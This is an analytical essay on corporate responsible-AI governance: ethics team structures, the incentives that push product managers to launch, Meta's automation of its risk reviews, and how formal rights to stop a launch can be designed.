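Training, tools and coaching may achieve little if staff have no reason to care about responsible AI. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed this at a technology organisation in 2023. Its governance team had written templates and training material and coached staff in using them. The researchers spent about 22 hours in meetings and conversations with staff, and found that data scientists mostly ignored the material. One skipped the fairness sections of a design template and filled in only the part about data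 sources, which she needed that day. Another said she would use the assessment templates only if someone made her. One team completed them afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

Nahar and colleagues then tried to make the work feel relevant. They used a language model to write short stories about severe and unexpected harm from a participant's own system. In one, maintenance software detects that a lift gets little use and keeps postponing its repairs, until the lift traps the disabled employee who relies on it. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who read blander ones, and found more kinds of harm. This was a single exercise, and the researchers accept that it would take years of observation to show a lasting change of attitude. Stories also don't give data scientists more time for this work. Some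 firms have counted good documentation towards staff performance targets, and Deng and colleagues found that this kept people doing it.

Without decision rights, the supplier's staff could find, measure and document the repayment problem, and the chatbot would still launch. Senior backing affects everything else, because senior managers pay for the time, set the targets and decide whether to support someone who says no. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, leadership commitment was associated with a 1.94- to 4.42-fold increase in the likelihood of each responsible AI practice, compared with workplaces that had no supportive conditions. Some of this association may run the other way, since managers who already follow these practices may be more inclined to see their leaders as committed.

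### Volunteers in 2019

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people working on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Most were in the United States, and they included engineers, lawyers, product managers and marketing staff. Eleven did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and fourteen worked on it alone.

The interviewees' organisations mostly acted when outsiders forced them to, usually through bad press. One interviewee who tried to raise algorithmic fairness kept being asked, "Whose job is this?" People who volunteered for fairness work struggled to fit it into their performance reviews, which mostly rewarded revenue. Product teams counted clicks and new users over short periods, but harm might take much longer to appear. Several senior interviewees thought colleagues had listened to their concerns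 only because of their rank.

Some had found ways around this. They argued that a problem costs much less to fix before launch than after it, or asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out. One person took screenshots of an algorithm's worst results and sent them to influential colleagues. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to launch.

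A minority of organisations had moved further. Staff there could escalate problems to management, hold teams to their promises, and take cases to internal review boards. They also valued being able to shape their own roles. But new processes didn't always help, because rigid incentives could still discourage people from dealing with the problems those processes uncovered. For example, some firms rewarded engineers for technically complex solutions whether or not anyone needed them.

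Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference. Thirteen groups of four to six people, from companies, universities, government and civil society, discussed an imaginary AI company with the problems that interviewees had described. Several groups said the first question should be whether to build the system at all. They wanted people at many levels to have a veto, from individual employees protected as whistleblowers to oversight committees, board members and investors. No other consideration would be able to overrule that veto. One group proposed regular town halls where employees could comment on the company's values. Others pointed out that the ideas depended on each other, since few people will speak candidly at a town hall if they fear for their jobs.

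The workshop participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI and did not have to run the imaginary company. A veto that hundreds of people hold and nobody can overrule would be very hard to operate. The interviews are better evidence, but they record what practitioners thought had helped and do not measure whether any product became safer.

### Ethics entrepreneurs

By 2022 more companies had dedicated AI ethics teams, but many team members still had to rely on persuasion. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for their work, much as a founder does for a new business. Ali and three colleagues spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars, then held the 25 interviews, of 30 to 70 minutes each. Four interviewees worked in machine learning without an ethics role and provided an outside view. The interviewees'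 employers had from about 6,000 to several hundred thousand staff.

Ali and colleagues looked for "decoupling", a term from the sociology of organisations for a gap between a firm's formal policies and what its staff do or achieve, and found plenty of it. Product teams often offered to help, but the outcome depended on whether a particular manager was interested and whether the ethics worker had been tactful. One interviewee, Dave, used to find out who had the most influence in a team before presenting results to it. Another, Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

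Ethics staff found late consultation harder and had much better experiences when a team came to them with only an idea. Several recalled cases where the right answer was to leave AI out of the feature, which is easy to suggest in the first week but almost impossible just before launch.

Companies also wanted numbers that ethics staff often couldn't provide. James, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, had to look for proof that it would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw evidence that strong, so the company left the feature alone. When ethics staff recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and usually there wasn't one. Someone once advised Dave that getting the chief executive to adopt one company-wide target related to ethics would change everything.

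Reorganisations also made ethics work harder. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried. Ethics workers who depend on personal relationships lose much of their influence when the company moves their contacts to other teams. Some large technology firms have since closed whole ethics teams.

All this left individuals to bear the risk of raising concerns. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his company, but he quit because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem near a launch and saw no protection for himself if he reported it. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". Interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who often cared most about the work because they had experienced discrimination. Ayesha,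 a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, felt she had to stay diplomatic with colleagues whose hostility reminded her of racist internet forums.

Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies are far too few for an estimate, but they fit the interviews. A few interviewees described a better system, which they mostly liked. It required an impact assessment at the start of development and sent sensitive products to a committee for approval.

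### What has changed since

More recently, Deng and colleagues found a clear change after about 2022. Companies created specialised posts, such as responsible AI engineer and AI ethics specialist, and some made fairness testing routine, where it had been a volunteer's project. The volunteers Rakova and colleagues met in 2019 are therefore a poor guide to large firms today. In one of the reviewed studies, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives more convincing evidence of change than comparing surveys of different people.

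The shortage of support has persisted. More than 120 of the 161 studies, including some from 2024 and 2025, reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Ethics teams remained understaffed, and many workers described burnout. Practitioners still worried that their work was turning into box-ticking.

Ethics can have more influence when a firm considers it early. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes practitioners who compared several ideas for AI products before anyone had built them. Ethical risks often dominated the discussion and were the main reason for rejecting some ideas. The practitioners had no sunk costs or launch date to defend, which may explain much of the difference from Ali's interviews.

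Nearly all of this evidence comes from asking practitioners about their work, and only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has an interest in defending its own responsible AI programme, although the review is critical of the industry. Most of the studies predate generative AI or ignore it. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace and the stakes may produce different problems.

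### One concern in three structures

Suppose a call-centre worker tries a supplier's chatbot before launch and notices that it keeps offering the highest instalments to people who say they are short of money. What happens next depends on how the supplier organises its ethics staff.

In a central structure, all four of them work in one office. The call-centre worker has to know that the office exists and write to it. The office opens a case, asks the product manager for transcripts, tests the chatbot and sends its findings to the senior executive who approves the launch. Its staff don't work for the product manager, and they see every product, so they may remember a similar fault in last year's billing letters. But the case may wait until after the launch. The product manager may also leave the arrears instruction out of the description because they consider it a commercial detail.

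A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that small teams couldn't "keep on auditing the entirety of products". He had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said ethical issues rarely surfaced at the company, although academics had publicly criticised its algorithms for racial bias several times.

The supplier could instead embed one ethics specialist in each of its four product groups. The specialist in customer service would hear about the instalments at the morning meeting, read transcripts with an engineer, and suggest a new instruction by the afternoon. This is the fastest arrangement when everyone agrees. If the product manager wants to wait until after launch, the concern may go no further, because the specialist works for the product manager and nobody outside the group knows about it. Even if the group fixes the chatbot, another group may write the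 same instruction into its debt-collection emails.

In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues from Stanford University and the luxury goods group LVMH studied a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units, using interviews and documents. The company had a charter of AI principles, but its influence on a unit depended heavily on personal relationships and local enthusiasts. Some units tested for fairness, while others looked only at performance. High-risk projects often had no single route for escalation, and a unit could deal with an incident without the rest of the company learning from it.

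A hub-and-spoke structure combines a small central ethics team, the hub, with trained staff inside each product group, often called champions. At the supplier, the call-centre worker tells the champion in customer service, who may get the instruction changed. The supplier's rules also require anything affecting customers in debt to go to the hub. The hub tests the chatbot, checks whether other products have the same fault, and takes any disagreement to the senior executive. It then tells the other champions what happened.

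| Structure | Where the concern enters | Who handles it | Where it can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | A form or message to the ethics office | Ethics office, then the senior executive | Nobody writes in; the queue outlasts the schedule; the description omits the key detail |
| Embedded staff | A conversation inside the product group | Specialist and product manager | The product manager postpones it; other groups never hear |
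| Hub and spoke | The group's champion | Champion for simple cases, hub for serious ones, executive for disputes | The champion is too busy or misjudges the case; the hub can only advise |

In a training course available by mid-2024, Microsoft described an Office of Responsible AI that set company-wide rules and reviewed sensitive cases. The senior leadership team made the final decision on the most significant cases, and a separate committee of experts advised both groups. Managers nominated champions from engineering and sales teams, who served "in addition to their full-time roles" to inform decision-makers rather than police them. The company also expected every employee to report sensitive uses of AI.

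This arrangement can handle many cases. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. About 30% of the sensitive-use cases came from members of its internal responsible AI community who build custom systems for customers, so concerns do travel from the spokes to the hub. However, these figures don't show how many products changed as a result of the reviews or how many concerns busy champions did not pass on.

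The champion is the weak point of the design. Someone who does ethics on top of a full-time job is in much the same position as the volunteers of 2019, but with a title and some training. If the supplier wants its customer-service champion to read transcripts, it has to take away other work and count the hours in the champion's appraisal. Otherwise the hub will hear mainly from the groups that happen to have an enthusiast.

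Growth in AI use is pushing firms towards a hub-and-spoke model. *Hub & Spoke & Hub*, a page in the staff handbook of the software company GitLab, describes a central team with one spoke and one group of champions for each business function. GitLab adopted this structure for its employees' own use of AI because the volume of work had outgrown its old review process.

### A panel that mostly wanted both

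MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 12 experts whether a firm should centralise the management of responsible AI in one function. Half agreed or strongly agreed, but 11 of the 12, including people on both sides of the vote, described some mixture of central and local management. David Hardoon, an executive at a Philippine bank, strongly agreed and also said each function should be responsible for putting the rules into practice. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF preferred a hybrid, with one function "ultimately accountable" for work done throughout the organisation.

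Belona Sonna of the civil society organisation AfroLeadership strongly disagreed. She accepted that a central team can apply the same checks to every project, but thought this becomes a disadvantage when a project is complicated. She also thought everyone involved in developing a system should help make it responsible, each according to their expertise. For example, the supplier's central office might send a standard questionnaire about a chatbot whose risks only the debt-advice staff understood. Paula Goldman, who wanted a central function to coordinate separate teams, neither agreed nor disagreed.

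Twelve opinions are weak evidence, and several panellists ran responsible AI programmes themselves. Their near-agreement also leaves open the hard question of what the central team may decide. The article's own recommendations are more useful on this point. According to them, a central team without clear decision rights will have responsibility but not authority. The article also warns that a team covering every use of AI in the firm becomes a bottleneck, while one covering only official AI projects will miss informal tools, such as a spreadsheet set up by someone in collections.

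### When everyone is responsible

The obvious objection to spreading responsibility this widely is that no one in particular ends up responsible. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the problem of "many hands", and Jafari Meimandi and colleagues treat it as a basic difficulty in governing AI. At the supplier, the engineer assumes that the product manager has thought about customers in debt. The product manager assumes the lawyers have, but the lawyers have checked only that the plans are legal. The chatbot launches with the fault even though each of them has behaved reasonably.

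Responsibility is even harder to trace when several companies are involved. The developer of the language model can't see the supplier's customers, and the supplier knows little about how the developer trained the model. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in such chains struggle to tell who is responsible for what beyond their own part.

Defenders of distributed work reply that many people can share a job while one person answers for the result. Engineers, lawyers and champions would keep their separate tasks, but the supplier could make the product manager answerable for harm from the chatbot, and the head of the ethics function answerable for getting concerns about any product to someone who can act on them. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose something similar for large groups of companies: minimum standards for every unit, central experts and tools to support them, and local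 staff who apply the standards and report incidents. In Stanford HAI's *Translating Centralized AI Principles into Localized Practice*, Jafari acknowledges that a firm may need to hire a dedicated officer, which is costly, but says regular meetings between ethics, security and data staff are quick and cheap to set up.

This reply is right but incomplete. A firm can distribute work and still name an owner, and the evidence from 2019 onwards suggests that not naming one was a common mistake. But naming an owner can create new problems. Some product teams in Ali's study decided that ethics was "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all of it to the ethics staff, who didn't understand the model as well as its builders did. An owner without authority also mainly serves to take the blame, which is roughly the position Dave resigned from.

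The proposal from Jafari Meimandi and colleagues is open to this second criticism. They advise companies to prioritise visibility over control, so that headquarters knows where units use AI and how they evaluate it but does not prescribe too much. This would help the supplier's executives learn about the repayment plans, but it would not help the champion whose product manager has read the transcripts, understood them and decided to launch on Monday.

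None of these studies compares the harm done by products under the three structures, so the case for hub and spoke depends on reasoning about where concerns get lost. It still looks like the best choice for a firm with more than a few AI products, provided that champions get paid time and the hub can do more than advise. A company with two AI products can probably do without a hub, as long as one person has time to review both and a product manager can delay a launch when that person finds a problem.

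## What authority product managers have to halt a launch

Whether a product manager can stop a launch depends on three things: formal authority to stop it, set out in writing; practical control over schedule, features and staff, which comes with the job; and the ability to use either and still have a career at the company.

The electricity supplier's product manager has no formal authority to stop the chatbot but has a fair amount of practical control. At other companies, a manager may have a written right to refuse a launch but know that using it would rule out promotion. A colleague without that right may still be able to postpone launches by email because the executive trusts them.

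### Holding back a product without a veto

Suppose the supplier's product manager learns about the repayment plans a month before launch and wants to do something about them. The simplest step is to delay the review meeting, which the product manager is responsible for calling. The product manager can also delay the launch by putting the repayment fault at the top of the engineers' list, ahead of work the launch depends on, or by taking an engineer off the connection to the billing records to read transcripts. None of this requires permission, and to the rest of the company it looks like ordinary project management.

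Limiting what the chatbot handles may work better than delaying its launch. The product manager could let it answer questions about bills and tariffs, and have it transfer customers to a person in the call centre if they mention a missed payment. This avoids the harm and keeps the launch date. But the executive paid for the chatbot partly to shrink the call centre, and may ask why staff still have to handle the customers who take up the most time.

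The manager could also stage the release, by giving the whole chatbot to 2% of customers and extending it only if those customers keep up with their payments as well as everyone else. This works only if the harm shows up quickly. Two weeks of data would be no use if the first instalment isn't due until the end of the month. The executive would also have to agree beforehand which result would stop the expansion. Otherwise the chatbot will probably reach everyone on the planned date, whatever happened to the first 2%.

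Product teams and ethics staff at some technology companies bargain over launches. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, report interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Some had agreed timetables with product teams that spread fixes over several releases. In one dispute, the ethics staff wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team saw that feature as a selling point and kept it, but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

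These bargains get something fixed, but a postponed fix has to compete with new features at every later release. Product teams also liked quick patches. One company added a blocklist before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other company systems.

Informal methods also leave a poor record. If the supplier's product manager tells the executive that the chatbot "isn't ready", the delay is easier to get, but nobody writes down that the arrears instruction was harmful, and the next product manager may restore it. A formal stop would take more courage but leave the reason on file.

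Product teams can use the same practical control to keep critics out. One of Ahlawat's interviewees said teams sometimes kept release dates secret. Another had to write software to scrape a product's outputs because the team had not given ethics staff access to a version that behaved like the real one.

### Who decides, according to ethics staff and product managers

The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed between February and July 2023 had little doubt that the product side made the final decision. Half of them worked at social media companies, and their employers ranged from about 300 staff to 300,000. The interviewees had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring a problem doesn't interfere with a launch. One applied scientist, brought in three months before a major release, was told, "It doesn't matter what you find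 or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Many interviewees thought product managers should decide. They saw their own role as supplying information, and believed they didn't know enough about the product to make the trade-offs. Even the scientist with three months to work in, who was frustrated that product teams gave up ethics for speed, agreed. Ethics staff who hold this view are unlikely to ask for the authority to stop a launch, and might not use it much if they had it.

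A release process with several checkpoints and named reviewers gave ethics staff more influence in these negotiations. Some teams first made the process optional, spent months persuading product teams to try it, and then got senior leaders to make it compulsory. Product teams came to expect the review and thought about possible harms beforehand. They also had to hand over documents such as risk assessments and test results, which senior leaders sometimes read closely enough to suspect that a team had picked its best data. Reviewers could require essential changes before release and leave the rest for later.

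Regulation had a stronger effect. One interviewee said that a single lawyer declaring something a legal requirement will override any amount of disagreement from executives. Companies set up well-funded teams for problems that existing or expected laws covered, such as bias in who sees an advertisement.

But this influence was largely limited to legal risks. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem carried no legal risk in the near future and fixing it would hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". Others had watched their teams drop work on giving users explanations and control in order to concentrate on compliance. At the electricity supplier, the ethics lead could not appeal to regulation, because the repayment plans are legal. A compulsory release process would help more, provided it covers harms that are legal.

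The interviews date from the first rush to add generative AI to products, and several interviewees had lost their jobs or expected to. Large companies have since made their reviews more regular. But the main problem is that ethics staff do not own the product. This results from how companies divide work, and there is no obvious reason it would have changed.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, which first appeared in January 2025, found that product managers saw themselves as guardrails, upholding standards that someone above them had set. Engineers and ethics staff in earlier research had described them as gatekeepers, who decide whether a product ships. The managers expected other teams to raise ethical problems, and when someone did, they often passed the decision upwards. The paper draws on 25 interviews with American product managers and a survey of 303 people.

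Some managers assumed that another team had already dealt with the issue, particularly at larger companies. One manager, Peter, described the many teams and the bureaucracy a product went through before reaching the market, and said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." The problem of many hands therefore also affects the managers whom engineers and ethics staff expect to decide.

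The most common difficulty survey respondents reported in using generative AI responsibly was that it was unclear what responsibility looked like, which 77% cited. A lack of resources or tools affected 46%, while 39% lacked training and 37% lacked incentives. However, 27% said they faced no challenges. That answer and the first should exclude each other, but together they total more than 100%, so either some people ticked both or the table contains an error. The order of the answers is therefore more reliable than the exact numbers.

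About 80% of respondents had taken at least one step towards responsible use.

| Step | Share of respondents | Who can take it, according to the study |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting private data | 46.9% | An individual |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 42.6% | Needs the organisation |
| Asking about a model or its data to understand its limits | 38.3% | An individual |
| Documenting data or models, or otherwise making them transparent | 30.7% | An individual |
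| Using methods that explain a model's outputs | 30.4% | Needs the organisation |
| Testing for bias | 30.0% | Needs the organisation |
| Auditing the AI tools | 25.4% | Needs the organisation |
| Adversarial testing, which means attacking a system to find its faults | 14.2% | Needs the organisation |
| None of these | 19.8% | |

The steps that managers took unprompted were small and took little effort. They did a quick "gut check" of a model's answers, kept customers' data out of other companies' models, or asked what was known about a model's training. These steps rarely slowed a product down, so nobody had to approve them. Clear incentives were linked with all the other steps but had no statistically significant link with protecting privacy or with transparency, which suggests that people do these two things whether or not the company rewards them.

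The study lists delaying a product among the actions that need the organisation's support, but the survey had no question about whether anyone had done it, so it can't show how often product managers halt launches. The survey also included people who only used chatbots in their daily work, for whom "protecting private data" may mean not pasting a customer's email into one. Only 49% of respondents described themselves as product managers, and most of the rest worked in product marketing, design or engineering. Google funded the research, and a large technology company in California circulated the call for interviewees.

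The study reports that good conditions made some practices up to fourteen times more likely. That figure is for adversarial testing, which only about 43 respondents had done, and it compares people whose employers had a policy on generative AI with people who had no supportive conditions. It is also an odds ratio, as are the study's figures for leadership commitment, and odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood. If 30% of managers without a policy tested for bias, an odds ratio of four would mean that 63% of managers with a policy did, which is about twice the share.

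The interviews show why leaders matter more clearly than the regression does. Arjun said that when leaders make clear that the company won't be reckless, everyone else feels free to raise concerns. Jack wanted management to tell employees that it would measure them on responsibility, because otherwise they would look only at growth and speed targets. Jae described what happens when a company blocks a launch without telling the team how to proceed: "I want to get promoted, but I can't because I can't ship this thing."

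### Why a manager may launch anyway

To put numbers on Jae's complaint, suppose that delaying the supplier's chatbot would cost the company $100,000 and the product manager a $20,000 bonus. Launching on time carries a 2% chance of $10 million in combined harm to customers and the company, and the delay would remove that risk. The manager would bear 1% of the harm, through lost pay and a damaged reputation.

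The expected harm from launching is 2% of $10 million, or $200,000. Delay avoids this and costs $100,000, so it is the better choice overall. But the manager's share of the expected harm is only $2,000, while delaying would mean a certain loss of $20,000, so a manager who considered only their own money would launch.

With these incentives, the manager would delay only if the chance of harm were above 20%, because 1% of $10 million is $100,000 and the bonus is a fifth of that. Delay is worthwhile for everyone taken together whenever the chance is above 1%. So for any risk between 1% and 20%, the manager gains by launching a product that should wait.

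| What changes | Manager's loss from delaying | Manager's expected loss from launching | Cheaper for the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20,000 | $2,000 | Launch |
| A safety delay costs the manager only $1,000 in bonus | $1,000 | $2,000 | Delay |
| The manager bears 12% of any harm | $20,000 | $24,000 | Delay |
| Tests show that the chance of harm is 25% | $20,000 | $25,000 | Delay |
| The manager would also lose a job worth $300,000 if the harm occurred | $20,000 | $8,000 | Launch |

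Threatening the manager with punishment is not very effective here. Because a disaster is so unlikely, dismissal after one would have to cost the manager more than $900,000 before delaying the launch became the cheaper choice. Making the manager bear 12% of the harm would mean a bill of $1.2 million, which few could pay. The company can reduce the penalty for delay much more easily, because it sets the bonus.

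The penalty for delay can also be too small. If a delay cost the manager nothing, the manager would have reason to wait even for a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same harm, and the company would spend $100,000 to avoid $10,000 of expected harm. The manager's choice matches the best overall choice when the manager bears the same share of the cost of delay as of the cost of harm. Here that share is 1%, so a safety delay should take about $1,000 off the bonus. No company can calculate this so exactly, but a $20,000 deduction is far too large.

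The company may not want delay either. If customers bear more than half of the harm, the company's own expected loss from launching is under $100,000, and it saves money by going ahead. Better incentives for the manager won't help in that case, because the company itself prefers to launch. Either someone such as a regulator or a court has to make the harm more expensive for the company, or the executives have to care about customers for other reasons.

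Managers will tend to learn the wrong lesson from experience. A manager who launches ten such products on time has an 82% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. After ten launches, that manager has earned $200,000 in bonuses and a reputation for good judgement, while a colleague who delayed all ten looks timid. Many managers would give up some money to avoid hurting people, but companies mostly promote people on their records, and the first manager's record looks better.

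The example also leaves out the risk of being fired for objecting, which may matter more than the bonus. OpenAI dismissed a product policy executive who had opposed a planned feature, although the company denies that this was the reason. A written right to halt a launch changes none of these numbers unless the company also changes what happens to the person who uses it.

### Meta's move to automated reviews

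Meta gave its product teams more authority over launches in 2025. In February, The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* reported, citing an internal post, that privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches and product teams would have the final say on which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product. Executives complained that privacy reviews, which Meta had introduced after serious privacy breaches, slowed launches.

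*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), published by the US broadcaster NPR on May 31, gave more details of the plan. It reported that internal documents showed Meta intended to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms for itself that it has met the requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, but would do so if a project involved new risks or the team asked for their opinion.

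Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that "it's not what they are primarily evaluated on". Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger had seen earlier self-assessments turn into box-ticking that missed significant risks, though he accepted that some automation could improve the reviews. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, thought automated systems could cut duplicated work. She thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need them, as long as humans checked the results.

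Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents seen by NPR showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

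Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, gave a fuller defence in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. According to Sherman, people write the rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and the system applies them so that nobody has to remember to. A person takes over if the system flags an issue or has no rule for it. Sherman confirmed that the process includes a questionnaire and an instant decision.

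His defence is reasonable for routine questions, because software won't forget a deletion rule as a tired reviewer might. But the system can check only what the product team enters. If the electricity supplier's product manager left the arrears instruction out of such a questionnaire, the system would have nothing to flag, whereas a human reviewer might ask how the chatbot chooses a plan.

Meta also automated paperwork at the same time as it changed who has the final say on a launch. It could have automated the paperwork and still let a privacy reviewer stop the launch. Sherman's answer deals mainly with automation, but the change in who has the final say, which the February report covered, matters more for the authority to halt a launch.

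In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 100 people from its risk organisation. Most of them reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025), which cites the New York Times. Michel Protti, the privacy chief for Meta's products, told staff that the company was moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Protti said Meta needed fewer people in some roles because technology could now handle routine work. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Meta's earlier assurance that the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews.

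Meta still answers to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, under a 2019 settlement. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* points out that the cuts seemed to affect teams that work on that settlement, which requires independent audits every other year. Such infrequent audits can find a process that has stopped working, but they come too late to stop any particular launch.

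By March 2026, AI was doing the first pass in most of Meta's risk reviews, while experts checked its accuracy and concentrated on new and important problems, according to Protti (2026) in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Meta wants manual work to be "the fallback — not the default". It carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year, and the system can now scan a proposal while engineers are still writing the code. That could be an improvement, because ethics staff elsewhere often first see a product just before launch. Protti says the programme finds risks earlier and produces better outcomes, but gives no figures for how many harmful launches it prevented or missed.

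Meta does have figures for a related system that checks changes to its computer code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that the system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. Engineers later undid these changes a third as often as other changes, and these changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. The system selects low-risk changes and leaves riskier ones to people, so it should have fewer incidents even if it reviews no better than they do. The figures therefore don't show that automated review is fifty times safer. The system also looks for faulty code, and a feature can work as intended and still harm its users.

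Meta gave more of the launch decision to people it judges on launching quickly, and then employed fewer people whose job was to question them. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether these changes have made its products more or less safe.

### Should product managers hold stop authority?

The best reason to give product managers the right to stop launches is that they know about a product before almost anyone else. At the supplier, the product manager wrote the case for the chatbot and knows why it recovers arrears quickly. The ethics staff in Ahlawat's study often learned about products through friendly colleagues. Members of a committee with a veto don't have a bonus that depends on one launch, but they rely on others to tell them about the product.

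Because product managers control the schedule, they can combine a halt with a repair plan and a new launch date. By contrast, if an ethics lead halts a chatbot two weeks before launch, other people have to rearrange the engineers' work. A product manager with a formal right to halt a launch could also say openly that a delay is for safety, instead of hiding the reason behind vague remarks about readiness.

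The objections are serious. The invented example shows that a bonus for shipping can badly distort a manager's decision even when the manager understands the risk perfectly. Many managers don't understand it, as Krieger said of privacy. Product managers are also often junior to the executive who wants the launch. Only 24% of those interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* were directors, and the interviewees as a group thought ethical decisions were for people above them to make.

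However, these objections apply much more strongly to letting product managers approve a risk than to letting them refuse one. Someone who is paid to launch is a poor judge of whether a danger is acceptable, but if that person gives up a bonus to stop the product, colleagues have good reason to believe something is wrong. Meta gave its product teams the power to approve risks, with fewer people able to contradict them. A firm can let product managers refuse a risk without taking any rights away from its lawyers, security staff or ethics function.

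The more likely problem is that product managers will hardly ever use their right to halt a launch. After an accident, an executive might then cite that right and blame the product manager for not using it. A company could also decide it no longer needs an ethics lead who can object, which would leave the decision to the product manager, who has the most to lose from a delay.

If the company protects the bonus of anyone who stops a launch for safety, it may get some false alarms. A manager who is three weeks behind schedule could falsely claim a safety problem to keep a $20,000 bonus. The company would deter most false claims by asking for a short written reason, which the ethics function can check against the test results. The written reasons would also give the ethics function a record of problems that product managers noticed and it missed.

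Product managers should therefore have a formal right to stop a launch, but they shouldn't be the only people who have it, and they shouldn't be able to overrule anyone else's decision to stop it. The supplier could give its product manager this right at almost no cost. It would have to change the bonus scheme at the same time, and give the same right to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the chatbot. If it can give the right to only one of them, the second person's right is more valuable, provided they hear about the product early enough to use it.

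## How formal rights to stop a launch are designed

If the electricity supplier gives its product manager and ethics lead the right to stop the chatbot, the strength of that right depends on how the rule is worded. Under the rule "Anyone may raise a safety concern before launch", the launch can go ahead while an executive considers the concern. "The ethics lead may halt a launch" is stronger, but an executive could lift the halt immediately without giving a reason.

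### The parts of a stop right

A rule that people can use under pressure must answer eight questions. The table gives two sets of answers for the supplier. Under the weaker set, the ethics lead has little more than a right to advise.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | The ethics lead, with the executive's agreement | The ethics lead, the product manager or the head of security, each acting alone |
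| What triggers it? | Proof that the chatbot will harm customers | A reasonable belief that it may cause serious harm, with at least one example |
| What happens at once? | Launch preparations continue | The release stops, and engineers keep testing and repairing |
| Who reviews it? | The executive who funded the chatbot | A senior manager whose targets don't depend on it |
| How fast? | No deadline | A first answer in two working days, a decision in ten |
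| Who can override it? | Any senior manager | The chief executive, in person |
| What do people record? | The new launch date | The concern, the evidence, the decision and the reasons |
| Who learns of an override? | Nobody in particular | The objector and the board, before release |

How often anyone can use a right to stop a launch depends largely on its trigger, the condition that must be met first. If the trigger is proof of harm, it might take three months of payment records to show that the chatbot pushes people into unaffordable plans, and the supplier intends to launch in two weeks. If the trigger is a breach of the law, the repayment problem wouldn't qualify at all.

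Participants in a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues wanted vetoes at many levels, with no one able to overrule them. At the supplier, such a veto would let one mistaken person keep a useful chatbot from customers indefinitely, and the company would probably respond by giving the veto to almost nobody. A company can more easily give many people the right to stop a launch if someone can override them, provided that the override takes some effort and leaves a record.

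### When nobody says anything

Some firms launch unless someone objects, while others wait until someone approves. The two rules give different results only when a reviewer is absent, uninformed or unwilling to speak.

Suppose the supplier's ethics lead is ill in the week of the review. The chatbot still launches if the rule is that it goes ahead unless someone objects, but it waits if the rule requires the ethics lead's approval. An unfinished test or a late document has the same effect. A team in a hurry therefore has a reason to hand over documents late under the objection rule and promptly under the approval rule.

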